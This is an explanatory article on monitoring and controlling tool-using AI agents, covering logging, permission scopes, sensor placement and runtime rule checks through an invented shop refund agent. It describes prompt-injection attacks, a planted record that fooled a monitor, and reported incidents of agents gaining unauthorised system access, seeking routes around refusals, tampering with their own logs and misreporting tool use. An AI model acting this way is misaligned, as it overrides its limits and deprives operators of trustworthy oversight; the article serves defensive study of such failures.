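# Monitoring AI agents that use tools, and how much control it gives their operators

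## AI agents, their tools and the people who run them

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, software carries the action out through a tool such as a search engine, a shell, an email account or a payment system, and the model reads the result before choosing again. An agent with an email account can therefore send a letter that a chatbot could only draft. Companies use agents mainly to write software, and less often to answer customers, keep accounts and operate web browsers. Because there is often nobody watching each step, companies monitor their agents by having a person, a rule or a second model examine what the agent does and raise an alert when something looks wrong. This may give a company less control than it seems to, because an alert that comes after money has left the account does little more than record the loss.

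### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents work in much the same way. A user types an instruction. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines it with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends all of this to the model as a prompt. The model produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with stated inputs. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

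The model only produces text. Nothing happens to a file or a bank account until the harness, or a tool behind it, acts on that text, so the obvious time to record, check or refuse a call is between the request and its execution. But the harness doesn't control everything. Codex's sandbox (the restricted environment in which its commands run) covers only the shell that comes with Codex, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The prompt is also an unreliable record, because Codex replaces it with a shorter version when it grows too long for the model. Anyone who wants the full history needs to keep a copy elsewhere.

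*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, adds the environment as a fourth place where oversight can succeed or fail, alongside the model, the harness and the tools. The environment covers where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach. A well-trained model does not make up for careless choices about the harness, tools or environment.

In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests with three tools: one reads orders, one sends email and one pays refunds. The shop permits refunds up to the price of the order, but the payment tool only rejects sums above €200. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived broken, and the agent makes four tool calls.

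| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | Read order 4471 | Kettle, €38, delivered two days ago |
| 09:14:08 | Read earlier refunds on order 4471 | None |
| 09:14:12 | Pay €38 refund on order 4471 | Paid |
| 09:14:15 | Email the customer about the refund | Sent |

The model then produces a closing message and the loop ends. The messages, tool calls and results make up the trace, the time-ordered record of one run. The invented agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, enough for 2,500 cases like this one. An employee who spent ten seconds reviewing each call would need almost 28 hours to review one day's calls.

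### Tools that read and tools that act

The two lookups in the trace changed nothing, but the other two calls moved money and sent a message that the shop cannot recall. Most attempts to classify tools start from this difference. NIST, the US standards institute, published *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* in 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. It sorts tools into those for perception (reading a database, searching the web), reasoning (calculators, planning aids, memory) and action (running code, logging in, making phone calls). A second NIST scheme classifies tools by how freely they can write (read-only, constrained or unrestricted) and by whether they work in a trusted or an untrusted setting. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* makes a similar distinction between "data" tools and "action" tools. It also lists agents as tools that other agents can call, with a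 refund agent among the examples, so one system can be an agent to the shop and a tool to another program. People disagree about whether an agent should be called a "tool" at all.

A tool that only reads data is safer than one that acts, but it can be dangerous when combined with other tools. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a small program called a server offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. A server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or open to the outside world, and the standard treats an unlabelled tool as risky on all four counts. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that the labels are only hints, since a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The same post discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", a combination of access to private data,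 exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted content can then get the agent to read the private data and send it out. The refund agent has all three because it reads orders, takes in whatever customers write and sends email, so its order-reading tool is dangerous even though it would be harmless alone.

Agents seem to be getting more tools that act. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. The figure comes from a UK AI Security Institute study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which estimated use from downloads. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify each as a perception, reasoning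 or action tool; human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time. He then weighted the tools by monthly downloads from the two main registries programmers use to install such packages. Download figures existed for only 3,854 of the servers, and each download counted as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers nine action tools and one perception tool, a single download adds nine uses of action tools, whether or not any agent ever calls one.

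The count excludes remotely hosted servers, cached copies and companies' private tools, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. When each published tool is counted once, only 36% are action tools. (A chart caption in the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share as 24%, which hardly alters the trend.) The 65% is good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that let an agent change things, especially tools that operate a browser or a whole computer, but it does not mean that 65% of what agents do is action.

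Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who connect their own software to Claude. Claude classified the calls, and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible and 73% to have some human involvement. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. By that standard, at least one in four calls in the kettle case is irreversible, so an average over all agents is a poor guide to the shop's risk. Agents like the shop's are also becoming easier to build. Stein found 47 public servers with payment functions in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

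Monitoring became urgent in 2025 and 2026 for two reasons. First, people began to leave agents alone for longer. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code, its programming agent, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Most stretches were still short, and the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Second, some agents entered systems without permission. Anthropic lists four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems.

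### Who can see an agent, and who can stop it

Four parties have a stake in the refund agent. The developer trained the model. The operator is the shop, which set the agent to work, gave it tools and can shut it down. The user is the customer with the broken kettle. A third party is anyone else the agent affects, such as another customer whose address ends up in the wrong email.

A model's developer sees only part of what its customers' agents do. When customers build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic sees individual requests but cannot reliably join them into sessions, and it cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place. It can follow whole sessions only in its own products, such as Claude Code. Some customers also choose to have the developer store none of their data. Bolin explains that OpenAI keeps only a decryption key for these customers. A developer that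 serves the model from its own computers can refuse requests or close a customer's account, but it cannot reverse a refund that an agent has already issued.

The operator is in the best position to monitor and control an agent, since it runs the harness or chooses who does. It can keep the full trace, withdraw a tool, cancel the password the tool uses or end the run, but it may not do any of this. Srikumar and Nguyen, writing about banks that use agents to take on new clients, argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call soon becomes impractically expensive, and that several companies hold the data and do not share them. In the shop example, the payment company and the email provider would each hold part of the evidence.

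What a user can do depends on the product. Anthropic says users of Claude's own apps can choose, for each kind of action, to always allow it, require approval or block it. For example, they can let the agent read a calendar freely but make it ask before sending an invitation. Someone who runs a programming agent on their own laptop is both user and operator. The shop's customer is in a much weaker position, since they see only the emails and the refund and can only complain.

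Third parties usually see only the effect of what an agent does. A customer whose address an agent sent to the wrong place has no access to the trace and may never learn that an agent was involved. If an agent tries to enter somebody else's computer system, the owner can block the connection and may have logs, but has to notice the attempt first and then find out whose agent made it.

### Monitoring, oversight and control

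People often use monitoring, human oversight and control as if they meant the same thing. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticise the confusion of oversight with control. In monitoring, a person or a program examines the agent's activity and raises alerts. Human oversight adds a person whose job is to judge this evidence and intervene. An operator has control if it can keep the agent's effects within its authorised scope, the limits of what the operator has permitted. *The International AI Safety Report*, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to correct or stop it when it behaves in unwanted ways. For Manheim and Homewood, control is operational and takes place before the event or in real time, so a shop that reviews its agent's refunds from last week is not controlling those refunds, although the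 review may help it control next week's.

An operator can have some control without monitoring. For example, the payment tool's €200 ceiling works even when no one is watching. Some people conclude that operators should focus on such limits and worry less about monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that relying on limits alone means assuming one can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for the failures one can't predict. A small example is the refund agent's €38 refund for a kettle that was never broken, which breaks no limit.

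Suppose now that a customer's message contains a forged note from a manager, and the agent pays €180 on the €38 order. That is outside its authorised scope but under the payment tool's ceiling. Monitoring gives the shop control over this payment only if four conditions hold:

1. A log records the action.
2. A monitor recognises it as wrong.
3. Someone with the power to stop the agent acts in time.
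4. The shop can limit or undo the damage.

Recording what an agent does is the easiest part of controlling it and doesn't guarantee the other parts. A log entry for an incorrect payment of €180 looks like any other, and the monitor needs the price of the order to detect the error. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, point out that an agent can fail at a task even when it finishes with no visible error. They treat monitoring as the first of four stages, followed by detecting the anomaly, locating its cause and resolving it.

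Assigning someone to oversee an agent doesn't ensure that they can intervene in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether staff are able to act, which covers their authority, skill, willingness and grasp of the situation, and whether a workable intervention exists at that moment. Staff also need to act quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. In that time, the refund agent would make more than 800 further calls. The shop may be able to recover the €180 from the customer's card, but it can't take back an email once the agent has sent it.

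The shop controls a wrongful action only if all four conditions hold, so four fairly good safeguards can together provide mediocre control. To take hypothetical numbers, if each condition held nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held, the shop would control about 66% of wrongful actions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Other lists of conditions overlap with this one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says four things are necessary and sufficient for a person to oversee a system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and intentions that suit the role. In the plainer terms of *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the person can influence the system, knows enough about it and about the effects of stepping in, stays attentive and means to do the job well. These conditions describe the overseer and include intentions, which a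 log cannot show but which matter because a reviewer who wants to finish early may approve anything. The list in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is closer to the four conditions given earlier. A reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and some way to change what happens, and approval is largely a formality where these are missing.

The conditions are easier to meet when the monitor checks a payment before it goes out. If the harness holds the €180 payment while a monitor compares it with the order, the shop can stop a wrong payment before any money leaves, though the customer waits a few seconds longer. If the monitor only reads the log that evening, the shop has to rely on the bank to get the money back. Neither check helps if the monitor mistakes the forged note for a real one.

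## Setting limits and recording what an agent does

A monitor has to compare what an agent did with what the operator allowed. If the shop has never written down what its refund agent may do, nobody can say whether a €60 refund on a €38 kettle is a mistake or a goodwill gesture. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University's IT faculty, calls the point where an agent exceeds its authority the "delegated-autonomy boundary". "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," he told The Indian Express. He expects companies to keep adding dashboards that compare agents with an unwritten sense of good behaviour.

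Arora warns that even an agent with clear limits may gain access to more tools and systems over time without anyone asking whether it still needs them all. Suppose the shop lets its agent read each customer's full order history in March, to spot repeat claims. In May it adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, so that the agent can send replacements, and in July it adds the marketing department's mailing list. Each change has a sensible reason. By August, a customer who tricks the agent can redirect other people's parcels and write to everyone on the mailing list, though nobody at the shop decided that a refund agent should have that power. Arora argues that none of this looks like an incident while it is happening, so a monitor that looks for incidents won't find it.

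He gives no figures for how common this is. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, and 21% said they had a mature model for governing them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to explain why agent records matter. The survey gives only a rough indication, because a company can lack a mature governance model and still have written limits.

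### A scope for the refund agent

The shop's existing rule limits refunds to the price of the order, but it doesn't cover most of what the agent could do wrong. A fuller scope might look like this.

| Subject | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read orders, send email, pay refunds | The harness offers no other tools |
| Amounts | Refunds on an order never exceed its price in total; no refund above €200; no more than €120,000 a day | The payment tool |
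| Recipients | Refunds go to the card that paid for the order; emails go to the address on the order | The payment and email tools |
| Data | The order the customer wrote about and its earlier refunds, without card numbers | The order-reading tool |
| Reasons | The goods arrived broken or late, or never arrived | Written instructions to the agent; a monitor has to judge |
| Refused access | No second attempt by another route; the case goes to an employee | The harness ends the run and raises an alert |
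| Changes | A named manager approves each new tool or higher limit; every permission lapses after 90 days | The shop's staff |

The right-hand column matters as much as the limits. The €180 that the agent paid on a €38 order because of a forged note was below the payment tool's €200 ceiling. A payment tool that looks up the price of the order would block that payment, even if the agent treated the note as genuine. The daily total limits losses across many payments. At 2,500 cases a day, payments of €200 each would come to €500,000 without any of them exceeding the ceiling for a single payment.

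No tool can enforce the limit on reasons for a refund, so a refund for a kettle that was never broken still passes every automatic check. Arora lists four things that current monitoring tends to miss. One is this kind of case, where an agent uses an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended. The others are slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only across a whole group of agents, and agents that edit their own logs.

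The rule on refused access should distinguish refusals from ordinary failures. Arora, discussing an OpenAI agent that looked for another way into an Australian Medicare website, argues that a new attempt after a refusal should count as a red flag. But tools also fail for reasons such as a slow connection. If the harness ended the run at every failure, the shop's employees would have to handle cases that a second try would have solved. The scope should therefore let the agent repeat a call that timed out but forbid it to look for a way around a call that a tool refused. This only works if the tools return different messages for timeouts and refusals.

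### Permissions, credentials and identifiers

Most of the table applies least privilege, the old computer security principle that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The principle matters more for agents than for ordinary software because an agent chooses its own actions, and a stranger's email can influence them. Permissions can also shrink during a run. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes a system called Progent that applies rules to the names and inputs of tools and can only tighten those rules as the run goes on. Once the refund agent has opened order 4471, such a rule could confine the rest of the run to that order.

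There is little evidence about how well such rules withstand an attacker who adapts to them. Toyoda and his co-authors know of only one published test, in which Progent withstood a single attack template. Tight permissions create extra work even without an attacker, because the agent will sometimes need something its operator did not foresee and an employee will have to finish the case.

Each agent should also have its own credentials, the passwords or keys it uses to log in to other systems. If the refund agent shares a payment login with the shop's accounting software, the payment company's records can't show which of them paid the €180, and the shop can't cut off the agent without also cutting off the accounting software.

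A credential identifies the agent to systems where it has an account, but the owner of any other website sees only an unidentified visitor. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in two 2024 papers, *Visibility into AI Agents* and *IDs for AI Systems*. These labels let outsiders tell which agent they are dealing with, so that they can block it or report what it did. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the use of agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature. They mention a proposal by South and colleagues to add credentials for agents to OAuth 2.0, the usual protocol for giving one program limited access to another.

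*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of what companies had adopted by the end of 2025, covering 30 widely used agents. Seven had a published, stable "user-agent string" (the line of text in which a program names itself to a website) and a published range of internet addresses. A website needs both to identify an agent, since anyone can copy the text. Six agents sent a string like the Chrome browser's from home or local addresses, which makes them look like human visitors. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could check the signature against a public key and confirm where the request came from.

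Some companies dispute that agents should have to identify themselves. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for somebody. It uses this argument to justify ignoring robots.txt, the file that lists what automated programs may fetch from a website. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has a point, since the user could have visited the same page directly. But a website owner who suffers damage needs to know whom to contact, and a human visitor doesn't usually make hundreds of requests in a few minutes.

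Identifiers also carry a privacy risk. Rao and colleagues quote a warning from Chan and colleagues that even if a label reveals nothing about a user by itself, the times and details of an agent's activities could identify the person behind it. Rao and colleagues also note that a hostile user can easily remove the watermark from AI-generated text, so a label in the text is weak evidence of who produced it.

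The refund agent rarely visits websites, so the relevant identifier for customers would be a line in each email saying that an AI agent wrote it and explaining how to reach an employee. The shop would probably have to add that line itself. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and platforms for businesses generally leave that duty to the business that deploys the agent.

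### What a useful trace holds

Limits that tools enforce take effect at once. For everything else, the shop depends on its records. The short trace of the kettle case, which gives the time, call and result for each of four steps, would be enough to reconstruct what happened but not to judge it. A fuller record of the refund might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:12 UTC | Puts events from different systems in order |
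| Trace ID | 7f3a | Marks everything that belongs to this run |
| Span ID | 03, started by 01 | Marks this step and the step that led to it |
| Agent and login | Refund agent 2, its own payment login | Separates it from other software |
| Tool and inputs | Pay refund: order 4471, €38, original card | Shows what the agent asked for |
| Permission | €38 still refundable; scope version 12 | Shows the limit that applied at the time |
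| Decision | Payment tool allowed it | Shows that a check took place |
| Result | Paid, reference R-88213 | Leads to the payment company's records |

It is easy to forget to record the version number of the scope. The limits may have changed by the time a reviewer opens the record six months later, and without the number, a payment that was permitted when the agent made it can look like a breach.

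AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that adds records of this kind to an agent without changes to the agent's own code. The package wraps each public method of the agent, which is a named operation that other code can call. The wrapper writes one record when the operation starts and another when it finishes or fails. AgentTrace sorts records into three kinds:

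- Operational records hold the method, its inputs and result, and how long it took.
- Cognitive records hold prompts, the model's replies and any reasoning that the model marks off from its answer.
- Contextual records cover dealings with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries.

All three have the same outer fields: a unique identifier, the kind of record, a timestamp, a trace ID and a span ID. The trace ID stays the same throughout a run, while each operation gets its own span ID and is nested inside the operation that started it. A reviewer can therefore trace a €180 payment back through the spans to the prompt that contained the forged note.

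Two of AgentTrace's design choices suit programmers looking for bugs better than operators who want control. First, the wrapper stores only summaries of inputs and results, and a summary that gives the number of inputs but not the refund amount would be useless for checking a refund. Second, the agent keeps running when logging fails. Programmers will welcome that, but a shop might prefer a payment tool that makes no payment when it cannot write a record. AlSayyad and colleagues say that the package adds little overhead, but they report no measurements of it and do not test whether the records help anyone find a fault or an attack.

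Other logging systems also have gaps. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares logging systems by what they record, where and how. Most record inputs, results and the surrounding context, but fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions that applied to an action. Wang and colleagues explain that software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to design the system to expose permissions and attach them to the right call. If the log lacks permissions, anyone analysing it later can only infer them. For the shop, missing permissions are the most damaging gap, because the €180 payment looks wrong only when compared with the €38 limit.

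The harness or the tool should write the record, since agents sometimes report tool use that did not happen, and the agent should have no way to change it afterwards. The Indian Express reports that roughly one in five of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had tried to tamper with their own activity records. Arora calls it a real weak point when a monitor reads records that the monitored agent can edit. AgentTrace adds new entries to its files without overwriting old ones, but its wrapper runs in the same program as the agent. An agent with a shell might be able to alter those files, depending on how the operator sets the machine's permissions. It is safer to send each record immediately to another computer, using a login that can add entries but not change or delete them.

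### Joining the records and paying for them

The shop needs to match its trace with the payment company's and the email provider's records. The simplest method is to send the trace ID with each request and have the other company store it. Without a shared ID or payment reference, the shop has to match records by time and amount. With 2,500 refunds a day, one goes out about every 35 seconds, so two refunds of €38 in the same minute are quite possible.

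Matching gets harder when agents give work to other agents. If a customer-service agent asks the refund agent to pay €38, the refund agent's log shows a valid request but may not show which customer or employee it came from. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems cover an agent's local activity well, but its links with other agents and components less consistently. Logs have to preserve the relationship between the two agents' actions as well as the actions themselves. One system in the survey does this at a shared gateway, which keeps an identifier for the delegated task and attaches the authorisation to each action.

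Different companies also record events in different formats. Most of the methods in the survey translate them with fixed rules, which someone has to extend for every new format. A system called FOAP uses a language model to translate them while the agent is running, and also keeps the raw records. It handles changing formats better, but in a prototype test the translation succeeded less often as the events became more varied, and it slowed down when many arrived at once. Even a perfect translation can mislead if the shop writes "paid" when it sends the instruction and the payment company writes it when the money arrives, because a common format would put both in the same column.

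Storage is unlikely to be a problem for a small operator. If each of the refund agent's 10,000 daily calls produced a generous 50 kilobytes of text, a year of records would take up about 180 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Srikumar and Nguyen's warning that full logging soon becomes too expensive to be practical applies more to companies that run agents on a far larger scale, and much of the expense comes from reading the records. OpenAI's review of its agents' activity involves 50 petabytes of data, over a quarter of a million times the shop's yearly total. According to The Indian Express, the review costs more than $500,000 a day, even though OpenAI uses AI to help sift the data. Participants in NIST's workshops said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and singled out long agent tasks as a strain on resources.

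Apart from any legal duty, how long the shop should keep its records depends mainly on how late a problem might be discovered. A customer may dispute a refund after months, and a gradual growth in permissions is only noticeable when someone compares this month with last year. Privacy is a reason to delete records sooner, since the trace contains names, addresses and whatever customers chose to write. The shop could keep amounts, permissions and IDs for several years and delete the text of emails after a few months. Its records would then still show that the agent had paid €180 too readily, but would no longer include the forged note that led it to do so.

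### Where the sensor sits

A log can contain only what its sensor can observe. Sensors are commonly placed in a gateway or in the kernel. A gateway is a separate program through which the harness sends its tool calls. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open a file, start another program or use the network. For the €180 refund, a sensor in the gateway would record the tool, the order number and the amount, while one in the kernel would record that some process had sent data to the payment company's address. The gateway provides the information the shop needs, but only for calls that pass through it. A kernel sensor can record nearly every action on the machine, including those of unrelated programs, but very little about what those actions mean.

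To measure this trade-off, Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which a model's decision can have an effect, and eight designs for placing a control, ranging from no control to one in the kernel. They work out which paths each design checks. Some results depend on the installation, so the table below counts only the paths that a design checks in every case.

| Design | Paths always checked, of 15 | What the control can inspect |
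|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | Full content of the calls that pass through |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1, and 1 more blocked | The same |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, and 1 more blocked | The same |
| The harness's own permission rules | 5 | Tool name, inputs and session |
| Harness rules plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
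| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | Values of the inputs |
| Kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and history of processes |

Five of the 15 paths escape every design except kernel-level control. Adding a gateway to the harness's own rules gives the operator more detail about the five paths those rules already cover, but covers no others. Most of the products the guardscope team classified use designs with narrow coverage, though the team usually relied on documentation alone. The only kernel-level control in its comparison is ActPlane, a research system.

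These counts come from analysis, and the experiments test only four of the 15 paths, using 15 actions. The researchers replayed the same fixed actions on each design without a language model, and used a separate kernel sensor called Tracee to establish what had happened. Before each run, they checked that the control refused an action it should refuse, so that they would not mistake a control that had failed to start for one with poor coverage. On the four paths, the results matched the predictions for the kinds of action they tested. One gateway design gave the same outcome with two different harnesses, which suggests that the position of the control mattered more than the harness. The predictions for the other 11 paths rest on reasoning alone. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and they have no proof that it is complete.

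The kernel design did much worse in practice than its 13 paths suggest. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions and stopped one of them. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls. It can only check the kinds of event that its developers have connected it to. Harness rules plus a gateway checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions. Together, the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, if neither interfered with the other. Toyoda and colleagues recommend such a combination but did not test it.

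An action counts as "checked" if it passed a point where a rule could have stopped it, whether or not the rule was adequate. Under the shop's old ceiling, a gateway would have checked the €180 refund and let it through.

A gateway may be almost enough to monitor the refund agent, which has three tools and no shell. If all three tools sit behind the gateway, almost everything the agent can do passes through it. Monitoring a programming agent that can run any command on a computer also requires a sensor in the kernel. Each permission an operator withholds is one less thing to monitor, which is a practical reason to write the scope before buying the monitoring software.

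### What operators lack and what developers disclose

The NIST report shows that ordinary practice is far from this. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants from companies, universities and US government agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. They had trouble setting a baseline for normal behaviour and deciding how large a deviation should prompt a review. Logs were scattered across systems, and companies had few incentives to tell one another about incidents. Participants also raised basic questions about what happens after an alert. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", and another found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

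The report lists problems that practitioners named but does not measure how many organisations have them. It covers AI systems in general, and its evidence dates from the first half of 2025, before many of the current agents existed. Better tools have appeared since, such as AgentTrace and guardscope, but neither can determine who in a company should respond to an alert.

An operator that buys a finished agent depends on the monitoring and controls that the developer provides. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied gave users detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning. Another six showed a summary of the reasoning without a detailed trace of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many of the business platforms, the public documents did not make clear whether a customer could monitor individual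 runs. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four had none despite working on their own. On some business platforms, operators could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents, so a feature with no entry may exist but be undocumented. A buyer who reads the documentation before signing a contract has much the same problem. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information. The share was highest for the business platforms, at 66%.

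Such platforms also divide knowledge of the agent between two companies. HubSpot's Breeze Agents, one of the index's case studies, let a business build an agent by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use the agents, while the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. If the shop built its refund agent this way, it could define the agent's scope carefully but might still have to ask the platform provider for records showing whether the agent stayed within it.

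## Checking an agent's actions automatically

Once the shop has a written scope and a full trace, it has to compare them. An employee can't read 10,000 tool calls a day, so software does most of the comparing. The software can apply fixed rules, run a trained classifier, or ask another language model whether anything in the trace looks wrong.

| | Fixed rules | Trained classifier | Language model as reviewer |
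|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Tool names, inputs and earlier events in the trace | Messages, or the numbers inside a model as it runs | The scope, the trace and sometimes the agent's reasoning |
| When it runs | Usually before the call | While the model produces text, or just after | Before each call, at intervals or after the run |
| What it costs | Almost no computing, but staff have to write the rules | Little per call, but someone has to collect examples and train it | Up to about two cents a call |
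| What it misses | Anything that turns on meaning, or that nobody wrote a rule for | Misbehaviour unlike its training examples | Cases where text in the trace misleads it |

An automatic check can be a fixed rule, such as the €200 ceiling on refunds. It can also be a trained classifier, usually a small model fitted to labelled examples. The shop could train one on past refund emails known to be honest or fraudulent, and it would quickly pick out frauds that resemble the old ones. Other classifiers use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Only whoever runs the model can access these, so a shop that rents its model over the internet depends on the developer to check them. A language model used as a check can assess a whole case, including whether a customer's story makes sense, but it costs more and raises many false alarms.

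### Rules about calls, history, time and meaning

Runtime verification checks a log of events against rules written in formal logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents and sorts rules by the information needed to check each one.

| Rule about | Refund example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Refuse any refund above €200 | The call |
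| Earlier calls | Refund no more than the price that the order lookup returned | Results of earlier calls |
| Time | A manager's approval for an unusual refund lapses after 24 hours | Reliable timestamps |
| Meaning | The customer's message describes goods that arrived broken or late, or never arrived | Something that can interpret text |

Runtime verification covers everything in the table except meaning. The rules that a simple ceiling can't replace are those about earlier calls. In two runs from a banking test, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number the lookup returned, while in the other it goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. A check that sees only the payment call can't distinguish the two runs.

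Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from public tests through MonPoly, an existing program for checking logs, rather than running agents themselves. In one of the tests, AgentDojo, the agent reads material that contains an attacker's hidden instructions. Another, STAC, contains 483 attacks built from steps that look harmless individually. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out or changing a setting.

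The five rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In AgentDojo's banking section, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because both the attacks and the legitimate tasks involve moving money.

Formal logic contributed little to these results. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction and then leaves the agent to work, so the recordings contain no approvals, and a rule that requires approval for payments flags every payment. The researchers note that a list of keywords would have done equally well. The refund agent also works without approvals, so this rule would flag every refund it pays.

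A rule that used the history did better by raising an alarm only when the agent sent money to an account that had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On the banking runs, false alarms fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates are based on only 25 harmless runs. Across the 700 harmless banking runs from all the models recorded in AgentDojo, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

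The monitor was also easy to defeat. The researchers added one line to each flagged run, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker as a recipient. The monitor then accepted the attacker's account as known in 94% of the banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of cases. The researchers fixed this by having the monitor trust a value only if it came from a lookup the agent had made. This stopped every planted line without reducing detection or adding false alarms, though it would not help against an attacker who controlled the tool that answers the lookup. In the shop example, the monitor would accept the kettle's price only from the order-reading tool's reply, even if a customer's email contained text that looked exactly like an order record.

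In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, one of the general rules fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at the harmful call, and in the rest none fired. A legitimate payment or email earlier in the same run probably triggered some of the early alerts, so those warnings were partly luck. A harness that waited for the monitor's result before running each call could still have acted on both the early alerts and those at the harmful call.

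There is much less evidence on time limits because none of the three attack collections the researchers used recorded real timestamps. The researchers wrote their own logs instead, and MonPoly correctly passed a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after consent. This shows that MonPoly can express such a rule, but not how many real violations the rule would catch.

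Rules did worst at catching harm that depends on what the text means. R-Judge is a collection of 571 agent records in which much of the harm is of this kind, such as unsafe advice or a leak of private information. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging records at random. The refund for a kettle that was never broken is another example of harm that depends on meaning.

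Rules can also fail because of simple mistakes. The monitor recognised approvals by searching tool names for fragments of words, and one fragment, "ack" for acknowledgement, also occurs in "Slack". As a result, 595 calls that added or removed Slack workspace members counted as approvals, and each one silenced the rules for the rest of its run. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack part of the test from 40.3% to 63.9%. Operators who write their own rules should expect similar mistakes and test the rules on cases where they already know the answer.

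Automatic checks take little computing time. At its slowest, MonPoly handled about 52,000 events a second, so it could check a day of the refund agent's actions in a fifth of a second.

### Judges that approve calls before they run

A language model can judge some calls that rules can't. The harness shows the model each proposed call and runs it only if the model approves. Otherwise, the harness asks the agent for an alternative or passes the case to a person. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judges work and what they cost.

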